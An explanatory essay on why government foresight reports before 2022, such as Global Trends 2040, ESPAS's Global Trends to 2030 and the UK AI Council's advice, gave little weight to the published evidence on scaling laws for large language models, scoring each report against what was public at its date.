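# Why government foresight before 2022 underweighted the scaling of large language models

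## What language model scaling is, and what was public by the end of 2021

Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. A single trained model can translate, summarise, answer questions and perform many other language tasks. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers published growing evidence that these models improve steadily when developers give them more parameters, training data and computing power, with little change to their design. Researchers call these increases scaling.

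Over the same years, several governments employed people to watch for developments of this kind, yet most government foresight of the period hardly mentions scaling. Governments may have consulted the wrong experts, or thought of AI mainly as a matter of job automation and autonomous weapons. Officials may avoid speculative claims, the literature they relied on may have come out too late, and public bodies may have had too few staff who understood machine learning. Another possible explanation is that nearly everyone missed it, inside government and out. All of these explanations assume that governments underweighted scaling, meaning that they gave it less space, probability or consequence than publicly available evidence supported at the time. That evidence concerns what the models could do, and has little to do with how fast the public later adopted ChatGPT.

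### Foresight, forecasts and signals

*Strategic Foresight for Better Policies*, a 2019 guide by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for senior officials, defines foresight as the "structured and explicit exploration of multiple futures in order to inform decision-making". By 2019, a number of countries had permanent foresight bodies, including the Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future, Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures and Canada's Policy Horizons. The US National Intelligence Council regularly published an assessment of the coming 20 years.

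A forecast is a dated, checkable estimate of what will happen, often a probability. The OECD guide distinguishes forecasting, which tries to predict the one correct future, from foresight, which uses several plausible futures chosen because they help in making policy. An old report with four scenarios for 2035 contains no prediction that could fail, so it makes little sense to criticize it for getting a date wrong, but it is fair to ask whether any of the scenarios reflected a trend already in print.

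Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter later. The UK Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* describes it as examining information for threats, risks, emerging issues and opportunities beyond the parliamentary term. According to the OECD, scanners may do desk research, survey experts or review existing futures literature, so a scan depends heavily on whom they ask and what they read. Cuhls (2019), in *Horizon Scanning in Foresight*, adds that scanning usually comes at the start of a foresight exercise and often stops at supplying information, before anyone interprets it. A foresight body could therefore have found a new language model in a scan and still left it out of its scenarios.

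A weak signal is an early, ambiguous sign of a possible change. The Government Office for Science describes such signals as beginning as background noise, or as something new and surprising, and says they may become part of a significant pattern when someone connects them with other information. A single computer program that writes a passable paragraph is a weak signal, but a fitted curve showing that errors fall across many programs of increasing size is a measured trend.

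### How a language model works

An LLM takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Nobody has to label the training text by hand, because the right answer is the next token in the document. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021), a Stanford University report, explains that the cost of hand labelling had limited earlier methods.

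*Better language models and their implications* (2019), the blog post in which the American AI company OpenAI announced its model GPT-2, offers an explanation for why a system trained to guess words can learn to summarise or translate: a large and varied collection of web pages contains naturally occurring demonstrations of many tasks. For example, a page that gives a sentence in French and then in English is a small translation exercise for any system that has to predict the English half.

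Researchers measure the prediction error with a quantity called the cross-entropy loss, the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | all earlier tokens)

Here T is the number of tokens in the test text. A lower loss is better. A loss of 2.3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 10% on the right token, and a loss of 1.6 to about 20%. The loss cannot reach zero on real text, since no reader or machine could always predict the next word.

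Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network. During training, a program passes text through the network, computes the loss and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, May 2020) presented its successor, GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, so its training took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.2 × 10^23 operations. Training compute is usually measured in petaflop/s-days.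 One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day, and GPT-3 needed about 3,650 of them.

Compute on this scale requires many chips working at once. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a network design that suits such parallel work and trains much faster than its predecessors. The paper presented it as an advance in machine translation. GPT-2, GPT-3 and most other leading language models of the following years are transformers.

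### The scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data or training compute. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the research arm of Baidu, the Chinese internet company, published an early large set of measurements in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They took leading models in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, trained versions of them on portions of the data that roughly doubled in size each time, and recorded the error. The work used about 50 years of processor time. In all four fields the error fell as a power of the amount of data, with exponents between −0.07 and −0.35. In translation the exponent was about −0.128, so ten times the data multiplies the error by 10^−0.128, or roughly 0.74. Better network designs lowered the error but left the exponent unchanged,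 and more data kept reducing the error at the same proportional rate until it neared its floor.

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, did the corresponding work for transformer language models in January 2020. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and found three relations:

- for the number of parameters N, L = (Nc/N)^0.076
- for the number of tokens of data D, L = (Dc/D)^0.095
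- for training compute C, spent in the best way, L = (Cc/C)^0.050

The constants Nc, Dc and Cc depend on how text is split into tokens. Each relation holds when neither of the other two quantities is the bottleneck. The compute relation held across eight orders of magnitude. The network's shape had little effect on the loss, even when the ratio of its width to its depth changed by a factor of 40.

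Because the exponents are small, loss falls slowly as scale increases. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a reduction of 11%. Halving the loss would take 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times. Going from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, a factor of about 117, multiplies the predicted loss by 117^−0.076, or about 0.70. The formula gives a loss of 2.3 for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger, so the typical probability assigned to the correct token doubles from 10% to 20%. This assumes that nothing else limits the model, but in practice the supply of text does. With 300 billion tokens for both sizes, the same paper's combined formula for parameters and data gives a factor of about 0.74 instead of 0.70.

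The paper also advises that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and the data only about twice as large. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the equations to describe scaling, and links this emphasis on model size to the development of large models such as GPT-3. It also repeats the caution that each doubling of model size or data lowers the loss by only a few percent.

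"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" gave reasons to doubt that the trend would last. Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain their curves and expected them to flatten eventually. They calculated that the compute law and the data law contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and suggested that transformers might reach their best performance there. GPT-3, published four months later, already used more than a third of that compute.

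GPT-3 was also the first severe test of the law. Brown and colleagues trained eight models of similar design, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and found that the power law continued for two more orders of magnitude of compute with only a slight departure. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a system can supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76% without any worked examples in its input, 8 points above the previous record, and 86.4% with them. This answered critics who had concluded that more hardware and data were not the way forward, because a doubling of model size between two earlier record holders had gained only 1.5% on the test. GPT-3 still did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another, and the team acknowledged that a fault in its filtering had let some test material into the training data.

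### What a non-specialist could have read

Few officials would have worked through these papers, but several publications made the same points in ordinary language. OpenAI's post *AI and compute* (16 May 2018) reported that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown more than 300,000-fold, whereas doubling every two years, the usual pace of improvement in chips, would have produced only a sevenfold increase. The body of the post, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, attributed most of the growth to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. The largest runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware, so OpenAI saw room for several more years of growth. The post addressed policymakers directly: "Foresight is essential to responsible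 policymaking". Carey replied in July, in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018), that experiments growing at such a rate would quickly become unaffordable.

The post's calculations put the original transformer's training compute at 0.089 petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 took about 40,000 times as much three years later, which any reader with both figures could have worked out.

The GPT-2 announcement of February 2019 was more concrete because it included samples of the model's writing. OpenAI said the model produced reasonable text only about half the time, even on subjects common in its training data, and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI expected performance to improve with more compute and data. It withheld the full model for fear of misuse and asked governments to consider measuring the progress of such systems.

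Three publications in 2021 summarised the subject for wider audiences. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) recorded a discussion in which participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. Several expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a survey of the field, explained GPT-3 in two paragraphs with a chart of accuracy against model size. The Stanford report of August 2021 introduced the term "foundation model" for a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. It had chapters on healthcare, law, education, misuse and economics, and noted that Google's search engine already depended on such a model.

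| Date | Publication | What an official without technical training could have read and concluded |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Vaswani and colleagues | The abstract: machine translation is getting better and quicker to train. Little in it points to general-purpose language systems. |
| December 2017 | Hestness and colleagues | The abstract and introduction: developers can estimate in advance how much accuracy more data will buy, in language as in images and speech. |
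| May 2018 | OpenAI on compute | The whole post: the largest AI experiments grow about tenfold a year, and a sensible planner would ask what happens if this goes on. |
| February 2019 | OpenAI on GPT-2 | The whole post: one general program can write a coherent page, and its developer expects larger versions to do better. |
| January 2020 | Kaplan and colleagues | The abstract and summary of findings: the improvement is regular enough to extrapolate, at least for a while. |
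| May 2020 | Brown and colleagues | The abstract and introduction: the extrapolation held for a model over 100 times larger, whose news articles people struggle to tell from human ones. |
| August 2021 | Bommasani and colleagues | The introduction and the chapter on one's own policy area: many services may soon rest on a few models that nobody fully understands. |

A fair judgment of a foresight document depends on when it was written. Before 2020 there was little public evidence that language models would keep improving with scale. Hestness and colleagues had measured the effect of data on systems much smaller than GPT-2, the compute post covered mainly image recognition and game playing, and the GPT-2 post presented further gains as a hypothesis. An official who overlooked the evidence available in 2018 missed a weak signal. By the middle of 2020 researchers had published a fitted scaling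 law and a successful test of it, and by the spring of 2021 there were accounts that took only a few minutes to read.

None of these publications combines the scaling law with the growth in compute, so readers had to do that short calculation themselves. If compute grows tenfold a year, the loss falls by about 11% a year for as long as both trends last. A figure for the loss means little to a ministry, and the formulas did not indicate which abilities would appear at which model size. An official might also reasonably have been skeptical of OpenAI as a source. It produced four of the seven publications in the table, built the models in question, and invited job applications in both of its blog posts. The Baidu measurements and the Stanford report came from outside the company, but the Stanford report appeared only four months before the end of 2021.

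## What government foresight of 2016 to 2021 said about AI

General foresight reports from 2016 to 2021 contain a lot about AI but very little about language models. How much this matters depends on each report's date and exactly what its authors failed to do.

### Three senses of underweighting

A foresight report can underweight a development by leaving it out, by mentioning it without discussing its consequences, or by treating those consequences as much less probable than the evidence suggests. In the second case, a minister might learn that a program can write a passable news article, but not what this could mean for schools, elections or the civil service.

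If a foresight report left out the scaling of language models, that suggests a fault in horizon scanning. If it mentioned scaling but did not work out the consequences, that suggests a fault in the interpretation that should follow scanning, a step Cuhls found many scanning exercises never reach. If it judged scaling too unlikely, that was an error of judgment, which better scanning would not necessarily correct. This last fault is the hardest to establish, because foresight reports seldom attach numbers to their scenarios.

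The following scale shows how far a document got with language models:

1. The document does not mention language models.
2. It mentions them as an example of what AI can do.
3. It includes a statement that their ability grows with scale.
4. It has a scenario that works out the consequences of that growth.

A report on public administration would be on step 1 if it left out software's ability to write text. It would be on step 2 if it mentioned that software can now draft letters to citizens, and on step 3 if it added that larger models trained on more text would probably draft better ones. Reports on these two steps do not describe consequences. To reach step 4, the report would have to describe, for example, a tax office in 2030 that receives thousands of machine-written appeals a week and answers them with a machine of its own. The scale does not measure probability, since the writers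 may have thought even a step 4 scenario far-fetched.

Step 3 needs a strict reading, because many official documents credit progress in AI to data and computing power. In its 2018 report on AI, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, attributed recent developments to more processing power, better algorithms and exponential growth in data. That explains past progress across the whole field, but an official could accept it and still expect progress to stop the following year. The evidence on scaling was more specific, showing that one kind of system keeps improving as its developers enlarge it.

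### Global Trends 2040

The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* (2021) is the most important case because of its date and its standing. It is the seventh in a series that the council has published every four years since 1997, early in each US presidential administration. Its *Foreword* is dated March 2021, ten months after Brown and colleagues presented GPT-3. When the report came out on 8 April, AI was prominent enough in it for Bloomberg News to mention it in a headline, *U.S. Spy Agencies Warn of Threats From Digital Currency to AI* (2021).

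The report treats technology as one of four structural forces, along with demographics, the environment and economics. The foreword explains that the council chose these areas partly because the available data allow projections with reasonable confidence. The technology chapter covers AI, materials and manufacturing, biotechnology and what the council calls hyperconnectivity, a world of constantly linked devices and sensors.

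After a short introduction, the AI section has five headed passages:

- **Labour:** AI will transform almost all industries, creating some jobs and eliminating others, so countries and companies will need to retrain workers.
- **Data:** organisations that depend on AI will need massive quantities of data, and those already investing in it will have an advantage.
- **Security and privacy:** authoritarian governments are likely to use the data to monitor their populations, and companies will be able to manipulate video for marketing or to promote a particular story.
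- **Ethics of autonomy:** opaque decision-making by AI raises the risk of unintended bias and unexpected outcomes.
- **Warfare:** AI will strengthen existing weapons and defences, and militaries are likely to develop techniques to confuse an opponent's AI.

Neither these passages nor the rest of the chapter mentions language models. The passage on data comes closest to scaling, but the council was describing data as an asset that organisations need to compete. It did not connect the amount of data with what a model can do, although Kaplan and colleagues had quantified that relation more than a year earlier.

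A graphic beside the text shows the trajectory of AI on a timeline from 1970 to 2060. One category is narrow AI, which performs one specific task and is illustrated by antilock brakes, aircraft autopilots, email spam filters, voice recognition, facial recognition and autonomous vehicles. The other is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match or exceed human capability, with a note that its "emergence and capability are unclear". That note was defensible in 2021, but GPT-3 fits neither category. It could do many language tasks, some of them badly, and officials who learned about AI from this graphic would have had no category for such a system.

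The council extrapolated elsewhere in the same chapter. It quoted estimates that the number of internet-connected objects would grow from 10 billion in 2018 to 64 billion by 2025. It said that biotechnology could affect 20 percent of world economic activity by 2040, and that the next generation of mobile networks could support up to a million devices per square kilometre, compared with 60,000 on existing networks. The AI section gives no growth figures, though OpenAI's figures for the growth of training compute would have suited the chapter.

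A long drafting process may explain part of this. The National Intelligence Council's *GT2040 Acknowledgements* refer to three years of research, so the council may have outlined the AI section before GPT-3 existed. However, it continued to add new events to the chapter. A passage on solving problems quickly uses the development of effective Covid-19 vaccines as its main example, and these did not exist when Brown and colleagues published the GPT-3 paper.

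The scenarios are about international order. According to the official summaries in the National Intelligence Council's *Welcome to Global Trends 2040*, the five worlds of 2040 are:

- a revival of democracies led by the United States
- a directionless international system in which major powers ignore the rules
- economic interdependence between the United States and China alongside continued rivalry
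- a world split into self-sufficient blocs
- a global coalition that forms after a food catastrophe.

Technology appears in two of these summaries, but AI is not the deciding factor in any of them. In the democratic revival, rapid technological advances raise incomes, and in the US–China scenario the two countries compete for technological dominance.

The National Intelligence Council's method did allow for sudden disruption, as the food catastrophe shows. In earlier editions, the council had also forecast the potential for new diseases and included pandemic scenarios, the equivalent of step 4 for a different subject. In 2021 it conceded that it had still lacked a full picture of how disruptive a pandemic could be. A scenario about language models might have been similarly incomplete, but officials could have corrected it as new models appeared.

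The council made no estimate of the growth of language models, so there is little basis for saying it assigned that growth too low a probability. It did list "runaway AI" among existential risks, with engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war, and described such events as low-probability and high-impact. That judgment concerns a catastrophe, and a person could share it while expecting language models to improve every year. The council did state likelihoods where it had a view, for example when it wrote that greater connectivity "almost certainly" increases vulnerability to cyberattack.

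The council consulted widely, from high school students in Washington to business leaders in Asia and environmental groups in South America. Think tanks such as the Brookings Institution and the RAND Corporation, along with the US National Science Foundation and several research firms, did research or wrote commissioned assessments. The council also held discussions with faculty and students at ten named universities, including Stanford, where Bommasani and colleagues published their report on foundation models five months after the date on the foreword.

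The National Intelligence Council thanked no leading developer of language models by name, but it said that it could not thank every contributor. It also wrote in the chapter that it had selected AI, biotechnology and materials "after consultation with technology leaders", whom it did not identify. Someone from an AI company may have taken part, but the AI section shows no sign of it.

### The British report of 2016 and the European report of 2019

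The UK Government Office for Science's *Artificial intelligence* (2016) came out the year before Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer. It grew out of a British Academy seminar on legal and ethical issues and, by design, contains little technical discussion. Even so, it has more about machines that write than either of the later reports. It describes email software that drafts replies based on earlier ones, newsrooms that use machine learning to write sports reports, and similar tools that produce financial reports and executive briefings. It also suggests that AI could help write advice for policymakers.

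The paper also discussed how such advice would affect the official who receives it. An official who never questions the machine provides no oversight, so the decision is in effect automatic. One who does question it may look reckless, especially if the decision turns out to be poor. Anyone who uses a language model to prepare advice today faces this problem. The paper warned too that a university degree would not necessarily protect employees, because some graduate jobs involve a high proportion of routine cognitive tasks.

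The Government Office for Science was less far-sighted about the causes of progress. It named computing power, bandwidth and large data sets as prerequisites for AI, and observed that data and computing power had "reached the point where it has become practical to develop machine learning". This describes a threshold the field had already crossed, and gives no reason to expect a system with ten times the data to be better than its predecessor. The office could hardly have known more about language models in particular, since Hestness and colleagues did not publish their measurements until December 2017.

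The European report, *Global Trends to 2030* (Gaub, 2019), dates from April 2019, two months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. The European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS), in which the EU institutions study long-term trends together, produced it after a year of consultation, with Gaub as lead author. Its passage on technology states that "Machine intelligence is beginning to rival human intelligence", a much stronger claim than OpenAI had made for GPT-2.

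Little in the passage supports the claim or follows from it. Gaub expected it to come true because of innovation in connected devices, AI, advanced robotics, wearable technology and 3D printing, but did not explain how these would lead to a machine that rivals human intelligence. She thought machines would gradually replace people, mainly in repetitive and mechanical work, with drivers, mail sorters and telephone operators among the hardest hit, though a machine that rivaled human intelligence could presumably do many other jobs as well.

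The report also includes a chart of technological tipping points, based on a 2015 World Economic Forum survey. More than 800 executives and experts in information technology estimated when each would arrive, and their average for "AI and white-collar jobs" was 2025. Foresight work rarely puts a date on this kind of expectation about office work. But the survey was four years old when the report came out and predates the transformer, so it cannot reflect the evidence on scaling.

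In ESPAS, Gaub divided developments into mega-trends, which are backed by a long record of data and are nearly impossible to change within a decade, and catalysts, which unfold over six months to five years and speed up or slow down other trends. She classed technology as a whole as a catalyst, and growth in training compute would have fitted there. ESPAS's *Introduction* warns that "simple extrapolation would not be foresight", meaning that foresight should also look for developments that nobody yet sees. But extrapolation alone would have predicted much of the progress in language models.

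### How the reports score

The table compares the step each text reached with the highest step public evidence supported at its date. The scores are an interpretation of the texts and do not come from the bodies that wrote them. The 2016 report scores 2 under a generous definition that counts any program that drafts text, and a stricter reader would give it a 1.

| Report | Parts scored | Closest approach to language models | Step reached | Step the evidence supported |
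|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, *Artificial intelligence* (2016) | Chapters on what AI is, productivity, government use, labour markets and new challenges | Software that drafts emails, news reports and written advice | 2 | 2 |
| Gaub, *Global Trends to 2030* (2019) | Passages on warfare and technology | Machine intelligence that begins to rival human intelligence | 1 | 3, as a hypothesis two months old |
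| National Intelligence Council, *Global Trends 2040* (2021) | Technology chapter and official scenario summaries | Synthetic media that distort truth and reality | 1 | 4 |

Only the American report is a clear and large miss, because the evidence published by March 2021 was enough for a scenario. The European report missed a weak signal that appeared when its consultation must have been almost over, so it would be harsh to hold it to step 3. The British report did about as well as anyone could have asked in 2016.

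Critics therefore overstate the case when they say that government foresight ignored scaling for five years. Their criticism is much stronger for documents that governments finished after mid-2020, and the table includes only one of those.

The scores do not rise over time, although the evidence grew much stronger. The oldest report covers machine-written text in the most detail, and the newest barely mentions it. This could easily be chance, since there are only three reports, written by different bodies for different readers. A specialist report on AI also has more room for examples than a survey of world affairs that covers AI in two pages.

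### Limits of the comparison

Three reports are a small sample. The table omits other general foresight of the period, including the National Intelligence Council's *Paradox of Progress* (2017), the UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2018) and NATO's *Science and Technology Trends 2020–2040* (2020). The NATO report would be the most useful addition, because it was published around the same time as GPT-3 and deals only with technology.

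The reports are also not independent. ESPAS listed *Paradox of Progress* among its sources. The National Intelligence Council thanked ESPAS as a foresight partner for *Global Trends 2040*, along with the OECD's foresight unit, Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, Canada's Policy Horizons and the UK defence ministry's doctrine centre. If foresight bodies read each other's work and meet at the same workshops, the same oversight can appear in several reports, and counting each report as a separate failure would overstate the evidence.

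Some official foresight did give AI its own scenario. The European Defence Agency's *Futures Narratives* (2021), prepared for an exercise held between May and July of that year, includes a future in which people understand AI as a god. At least one public body was therefore willing to publish very speculative material about AI. Such a scenario would reach step 4 only if it rested on the growth of language models, and a dramatic story about AI need not depend on any particular technology. Several more specialised public documents did discuss language models, and they are a better test of why the general reports did not.

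Published reports reveal little about the advice that ministers and presidents received in private. *National Intelligence Council Releases Global Trends Report* (2021) describes *Global Trends 2040* as an unclassified assessment. According to the foreword of *Global Trends 2040*, the report does not represent the coordinated view of the US intelligence community. Analysts elsewhere may have written about GPT-3 in classified or internal papers, and a low score for a public document cannot rule this out. Public reports still matter because other governments, companies and universities could read only those.

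A report can discuss an idea without using the usual term for it. The National Intelligence Council expected AI to bring personalised education and improved software for everyday tasks by 2040, and it warned that synthetic media could destabilise societies at a scale and speed far beyond current disinformation. Language models could plausibly be used for all of these, since synthetic media can include text. The idea of scaling is harder to find under another name. The closest candidate is the council's description of AI as enabled by concurrent increases in high-quality data, computing capability and high-speed communication links, which someone could have written with or without knowing the work of Kaplan and colleagues.

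## The view that governments asked the wrong experts

If foresight bodies consulted outside experts who expected little from language models, their reports would have contained little about the models, however carefully officials did the rest of the work. On this view, better-informed people were available at the time and would have told governments something different.

### The case against Britain's advisers

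*A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument about Britain. The Tony Blair Institute published the report in June 2023, with a foreword by Blair, a former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader. The report says that British advisory bodies had not noticed transformers or LLMs until ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, was headline news. If that is right, the advisers missed the transformer for more than five years. Even in 2023, the report found little or no mention of LLMs or AGI in the latest AI strategies of the government, the University of Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science.

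Their explanation starts with the history of neural networks, which improved little for decades although researchers already knew backpropagation, the method for working out how to adjust each parameter during training. Most of the field turned to other approaches, while a small community around Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Jürgen Schmidhuber carried on. Most researchers changed their minds after the success in 2012 of AlexNet, a neural network that ran on graphics chips developed for gaming. In Britain, according to Macon-Cooney and colleagues, neural networks stayed out of favour until about 2013. A professor senior enough to advise a minister in 2018 had therefore probably trained, published and won promotion in a field that largely dismissed them. The team compared the shift to neural networks with one in biology, where molecular biology displaced the biochemical approaches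 of the 1940s within about a decade.

After 2012, private money poured into AI, and progress began to depend on computing power and engineering that few universities could afford. Macon-Cooney and colleagues concluded that technology companies had most of the expertise in the newest AI. The earlier table of public evidence supports this conclusion, since six of the seven publications it lists as establishing scaling came mainly from companies.

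Company researchers who had watched the error fall roughly as predicted through a series of models also had good reason to expect the same from the next one. Academics could read the GPT-3 paper, but training the model took far more compute than a university department could buy, so those who doubted results from the largest models had to trust the company that reported them or wait.

Macon-Cooney and colleagues wrote with hindsight, however, and they named no company expert whom the government had ignored before 2022. They said industry figures had predicted some advances and privately warned of major risks, but did not say when, and outsiders cannot check a private warning. They also acknowledged that the speed of progress had surprised some of AI's pioneers, and that five years earlier the consensus had been that automation would reach the creative industries late. A minister who consulted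 those pioneers in 2018 might therefore have learned only a little more.

Company experts also have their own interests. Macon-Cooney and colleagues thanked three people from DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, and two from Faculty, a British AI company. Those contacts gave the team access to current knowledge, but may have made company expertise look more reliable than it was. The team recognized this risk, and wanted better public research partly so that the government could get advice free of conflicts of interest.

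The line between universities and companies is also less clear than the argument suggests. Most of the researchers who kept working on neural networks while they were unpopular were at universities. Macon-Cooney and colleagues themselves cited Mila, the publicly funded Montreal institute that Bengio led, as evidence that public laboratories can do first-rate AI research. And from 2020 anyone could read the main results on scaling, so a ministry needed only an adviser who thought those results mattered, and that person could have worked at a university or a company.

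### The Alan Turing Institute

Macon-Cooney and colleagues were especially critical of the Turing Institute, which they said had "demonstrably not kept the UK at the cutting edge" of AI. They did not think lack of money was the only reason, because Mila and EleutherAI, an open-source AI developer, had made a lot of progress on relatively low budgets. They wanted the government to end the institute's AI work and fund a new national laboratory instead, because they thought modern AI required too many staff changes for reform to be enough. The institute would keep its work on digital twins, which are detailed computer models of real objects and systems.

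Two years earlier, the government's own advisory committee, the AI Council, had come to nearly the opposite conclusion. Its *AI Roadmap*, published on 6 January 2021, credited the institute with a pivotal role in promoting AI research, noted that it then had 369 fellows, and asked for assured long-term public funding. The Roadmap's main complaint was that the institute's original membership model shut out excellent research teams in other parts of the country. This praise was not entirely independent, because Adrian Smith, the institute's director, attended the Council as a member, according to its minutes for September 2021 (AI Council, 2021).

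Both judgments are mostly about research, and a weak research institute harms foresight only if the people who write foresight reports depend on it. British ones may have, since the Council credited the institute with policy advice across government. The institute's weakness can hardly explain why American and European reports overlooked language models. The institute had also been discussing LLMs with public and private partners through a programme on foundation models, according to the AI Council's *The UK Large Language Models opportunity* (2022), a draft memo from December of that year. Such programmes take time to set up, so somebody there had probably seen the need before ChatGPT appeared, although this isn't evidence of what the institute was doing before 2022.

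### The AI Council's members and what they wrote

The AI Council is a good test of the argument because it published both its membership and its advice. The government's web page *AI Council* lists 19 members, with roughly as many from business as from universities. They included Lila Ibrahim of DeepMind and Marc Warner, who worked at Faculty and whom Macon-Cooney and colleagues thanked in a report that recommended dissolving the Council. Chris Bishop of Microsoft Research was also a member for a time. This membership does not fit the view that the government consulted a committee of professors who had missed the change in their field.

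The company members did attend meetings. The minutes list Bishop at the meeting of 11 June 2020, within weeks of the GPT-3 paper (AI Council, 2020), and again in September, with Warner. Ibrahim attended in March 2021 (AI Council, 2021) and at several later meetings. Their attendance shows only that they had the opportunity to bring up language models. Members sat as individuals and did not represent their employers, so Ibrahim had no duty to pass on what DeepMind knew.

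Near its start, the Council's *AI Roadmap* of early 2021 attributes recent progress in computer vision, speech recognition and language processing to increases in training data, networks and computing power "by factors of a million or more", along with changes to algorithms that were often quite old. This is a good short summary of scaling, and closer to the published evidence than anything in *Global Trends 2040*, which appeared three months later. But the Council's members were explaining past progress, as the Joint Research Centre had done in 2018, and did not ask what another increase of the same size would do. The passage deserves a 2 on the four-step scale, or a 3 on a generous reading.

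The members then looked elsewhere for the next advances. They wanted the Turing Institute to keep Britain at the forefront of "next-generation" AI, such as machine learning from small data sets and new neural interfaces, which connect computers to the nervous system. They hoped this would let the country "leap-frog" current machine learning. In the chapter on data, they also advised the government not to concentrate only on the volume of data, because some coming technologies would work with much smaller data sets. The members did not mention GPT-3 in the chapters on research, skills and data, although they cited a DeepMind result on protein structure from November 2020, six months after the GPT-3 paper.

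The members knew that size had driven progress and still gave more attention to methods that would need less of it, so a lack of informed people does not explain this very well. Their task may have influenced them, since they were advising a country that could not outspend the United States, and methods that need little data would appeal to such a country. They may also have been right about some of these methods, and mistaken only in thinking that large models were the technology to overtake.

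Fifteen members of the AI Council met for two hours on 27 September 2022, two months before ChatGPT was released. According to the minutes (AI Council, 2022), they discussed the new government's priorities, the regulation of AI, a Turing Institute report on regulators, the National AI Strategy and research funding. The minutes contain no reference to language models or foundation models. Ibrahim attended, while Bishop and Warner sent their apologies. Officials or guests opened each item with an update and members responded, so members had little occasion to raise a technology that was not on the agenda.

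By December the same committee considered LLMs urgent, and its draft memo came close to step 4. Members called for "national and sovereign capability" in LLMs and warned that Britain was already behind. They expected the models' performance to accelerate significantly in the coming years, given how much American and Chinese companies were investing. They described systems that could tutor students individually, summarise complex patient records for doctors, and help citizens find public services. They also described new threats that could emerge within two to five years, such as models that search computer code for weaknesses and write programs to exploit them.

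The memo also reversed some of the Council's earlier thinking. In 2021 members had suggested a national network of AI centres to spread research and development across the regions. Now they argued that LLMs, unlike other AI methods, required a critical mass of resources and expertise. They wrote that these models had developed rapidly over the previous five years, which included the months when they wrote the *AI Roadmap*.

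ChatGPT may not have prompted the memo. The members gave GPT-3 as their example of recent progress and did not mention ChatGPT, so they may have started work before the chatbot appeared at the end of November. Either way, new experts were not the reason the Council changed its advice, since all fifteen people who attended in September are on the final list of members. Within a season, largely the same committee went from recording nothing about language models to asking for a national programme.

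The Council's terms of reference suggest a simpler explanation, which is that it may have had suitable members who spent their time on other questions. One of its aims was to "horizon scan for new AI technologies, applications and their impact", but its three main areas of focus were public understanding, skills and data sharing. The Council seems to have recognised a need for something faster, because in a later paper on foundation models it asked for independent expert advice that moves quickly to identify emerging issues. It held its last meeting on 21 June 2023, the same month that Macon-Cooney and colleagues recommended its dissolution.

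### What language researchers believed in 2022

A survey is a better guide than a committee to what a government would have heard from experts in general, because a committee's output depends a great deal on its agenda and on a few active members. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey, conducted in May and June 2022, of people who work in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. The results are based on 327 respondents who had each co-authored at least two recent papers in the publications of the Association for Computational Linguistics; 73% worked in academia and 22% in industry. Respondents said whether they agreed with each of a series of statements, then guessed how many of their colleagues would agree.

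Only 17% of respondents agreed with the strongest statement about scaling. On average, they had guessed that 47% would, the largest error in the survey. A government that asked one of these researchers what the field thought would probably have heard that scaling had many more believers than it did.

Language researchers could disagree with the claim and still expect a lot from larger models, so the low figure does not show that they expected little. In Michael and colleagues' wording, the claim was that scaled-up versions of existing techniques, with the data and compute that could exist this century, would be enough to "practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP". Someone who expected larger models to solve nine important problems out of ten would have had to disagree, as would someone who expected them to solve all ten after one new idea about their design.

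The table shows how a researcher who expected large gains from scaling could have answered five of the statements. The percentages include people who agreed only weakly.

| Statement, in short | Share who agreed | Possible answer from someone who expected large gains from scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled-up existing techniques will be enough to solve any important problem in NLP | 17% | Disagree, because a single exception is enough |
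| Explicit linguistic structure will be necessary for some important problems | 50% | Agree, for the same reason |
| The field focuses too much on scaling | 72% | Agree, because this is about research priorities |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | Probably agree |
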